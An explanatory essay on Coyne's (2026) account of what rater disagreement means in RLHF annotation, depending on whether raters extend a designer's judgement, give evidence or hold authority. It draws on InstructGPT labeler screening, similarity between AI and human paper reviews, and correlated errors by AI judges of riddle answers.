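Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that whether disagreement among raters is a defect depends on what the raters are supposed to contribute. They may extend the designer's judgement to cases the designer has no time for, supply evidence, or have the authority to decide how a system should behave. Evidence can be about either a fact or what a community thinks, so there are four cases in total.

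| The rater's role | What one approval means | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designer's judgement | The designer would probably approve too | At least one rater has misread the designer |
| Giving evidence about a fact | One witness believes the answer is right | At least one rater is wrong |
| Giving evidence about people's preferences | One person in a survey said yes | People differ, which is part of the finding |
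| Holding authority | A decision, if the rater has the standing to make it | The group needs a fair way to decide |

Coyne considers kappa and alpha appropriate in the first two cases but not in the others, where there is no reason to expect raters to agree.

If raters extend the designer's judgement, the designer can overrule them. Coyne places OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project in this category because its researchers said they were training the model towards their own preferences. They also favoured labelers who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. This screening raises agreement among the selected labelers, so their agreement is weak evidence of what outsiders would think.

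One approval is very weak evidence about users' preferences. Suppose we start by treating every share of users who would approve an output, from none to all, as equally likely. One approval raises the expected share from a half to two thirds, but the 95% interval still runs from 16% to 99%.

Coyne finds it implausible that a lone annotator has authority simply by being an annotator. A random or representative group might have it, if the developers consent to be bound by the group's judgment. Other approvers do have authority of their own. A client who commissions a speech can decide whether to accept it, and no held-out rater can show that decision to be mistaken. But the client's acceptance only settles that the job is done and doesn't establish that the speech is good.

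Instructions often leave the rater's role unclear. InstructGPT's labelers had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but they were not told whose idea of harm to apply. Coyne suggests that raters may therefore answer different questions, which would explain some of the low agreement in this field.

Even raters with the same role can be useful because they notice different things, which a correlation between their scores doesn't measure. Baumann and colleagues compared the weaknesses and questions sections of reviews of the same ICLR paper for similarity in meaning and wording. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.66 for ICLR's own reviews and 0.84 for AI reviews. All the AI reviewers had the same instructions, which probably explains part of the difference.

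Some tasks, however, have right answers. If one doctor approves a dose of medicine and another calls it dangerous, their disagreement isn't a healthy diversity of views. Coyne accepts this and uses medication dosage as an example of evidence about a fact. Many works raise both kinds of question. Whether a proof is valid has a right answer, but whether the theorem is interesting may not. A single approval combines the two judgments. Coyne recommends asking about such qualities separately, with raters and methods suited to each.

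Disagreement is also worth keeping when right answers exist, because it helps show where to look for mistakes. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two AI judges decided whether answers to riddles from many cultures were correct. People disagreed with each other on 27% of the answers that divided the AI judges, about eight times the rate for the other answers. A person with limited time could usefully start with the disputed answers. Each judge agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other, with a kappa of about 0.8, but the two judges shared about two thirds of their errors, and each rejected at least a quarter of the valid answers that differed from the expected one. Checking only the disputed answers would miss the errors the judges shared.
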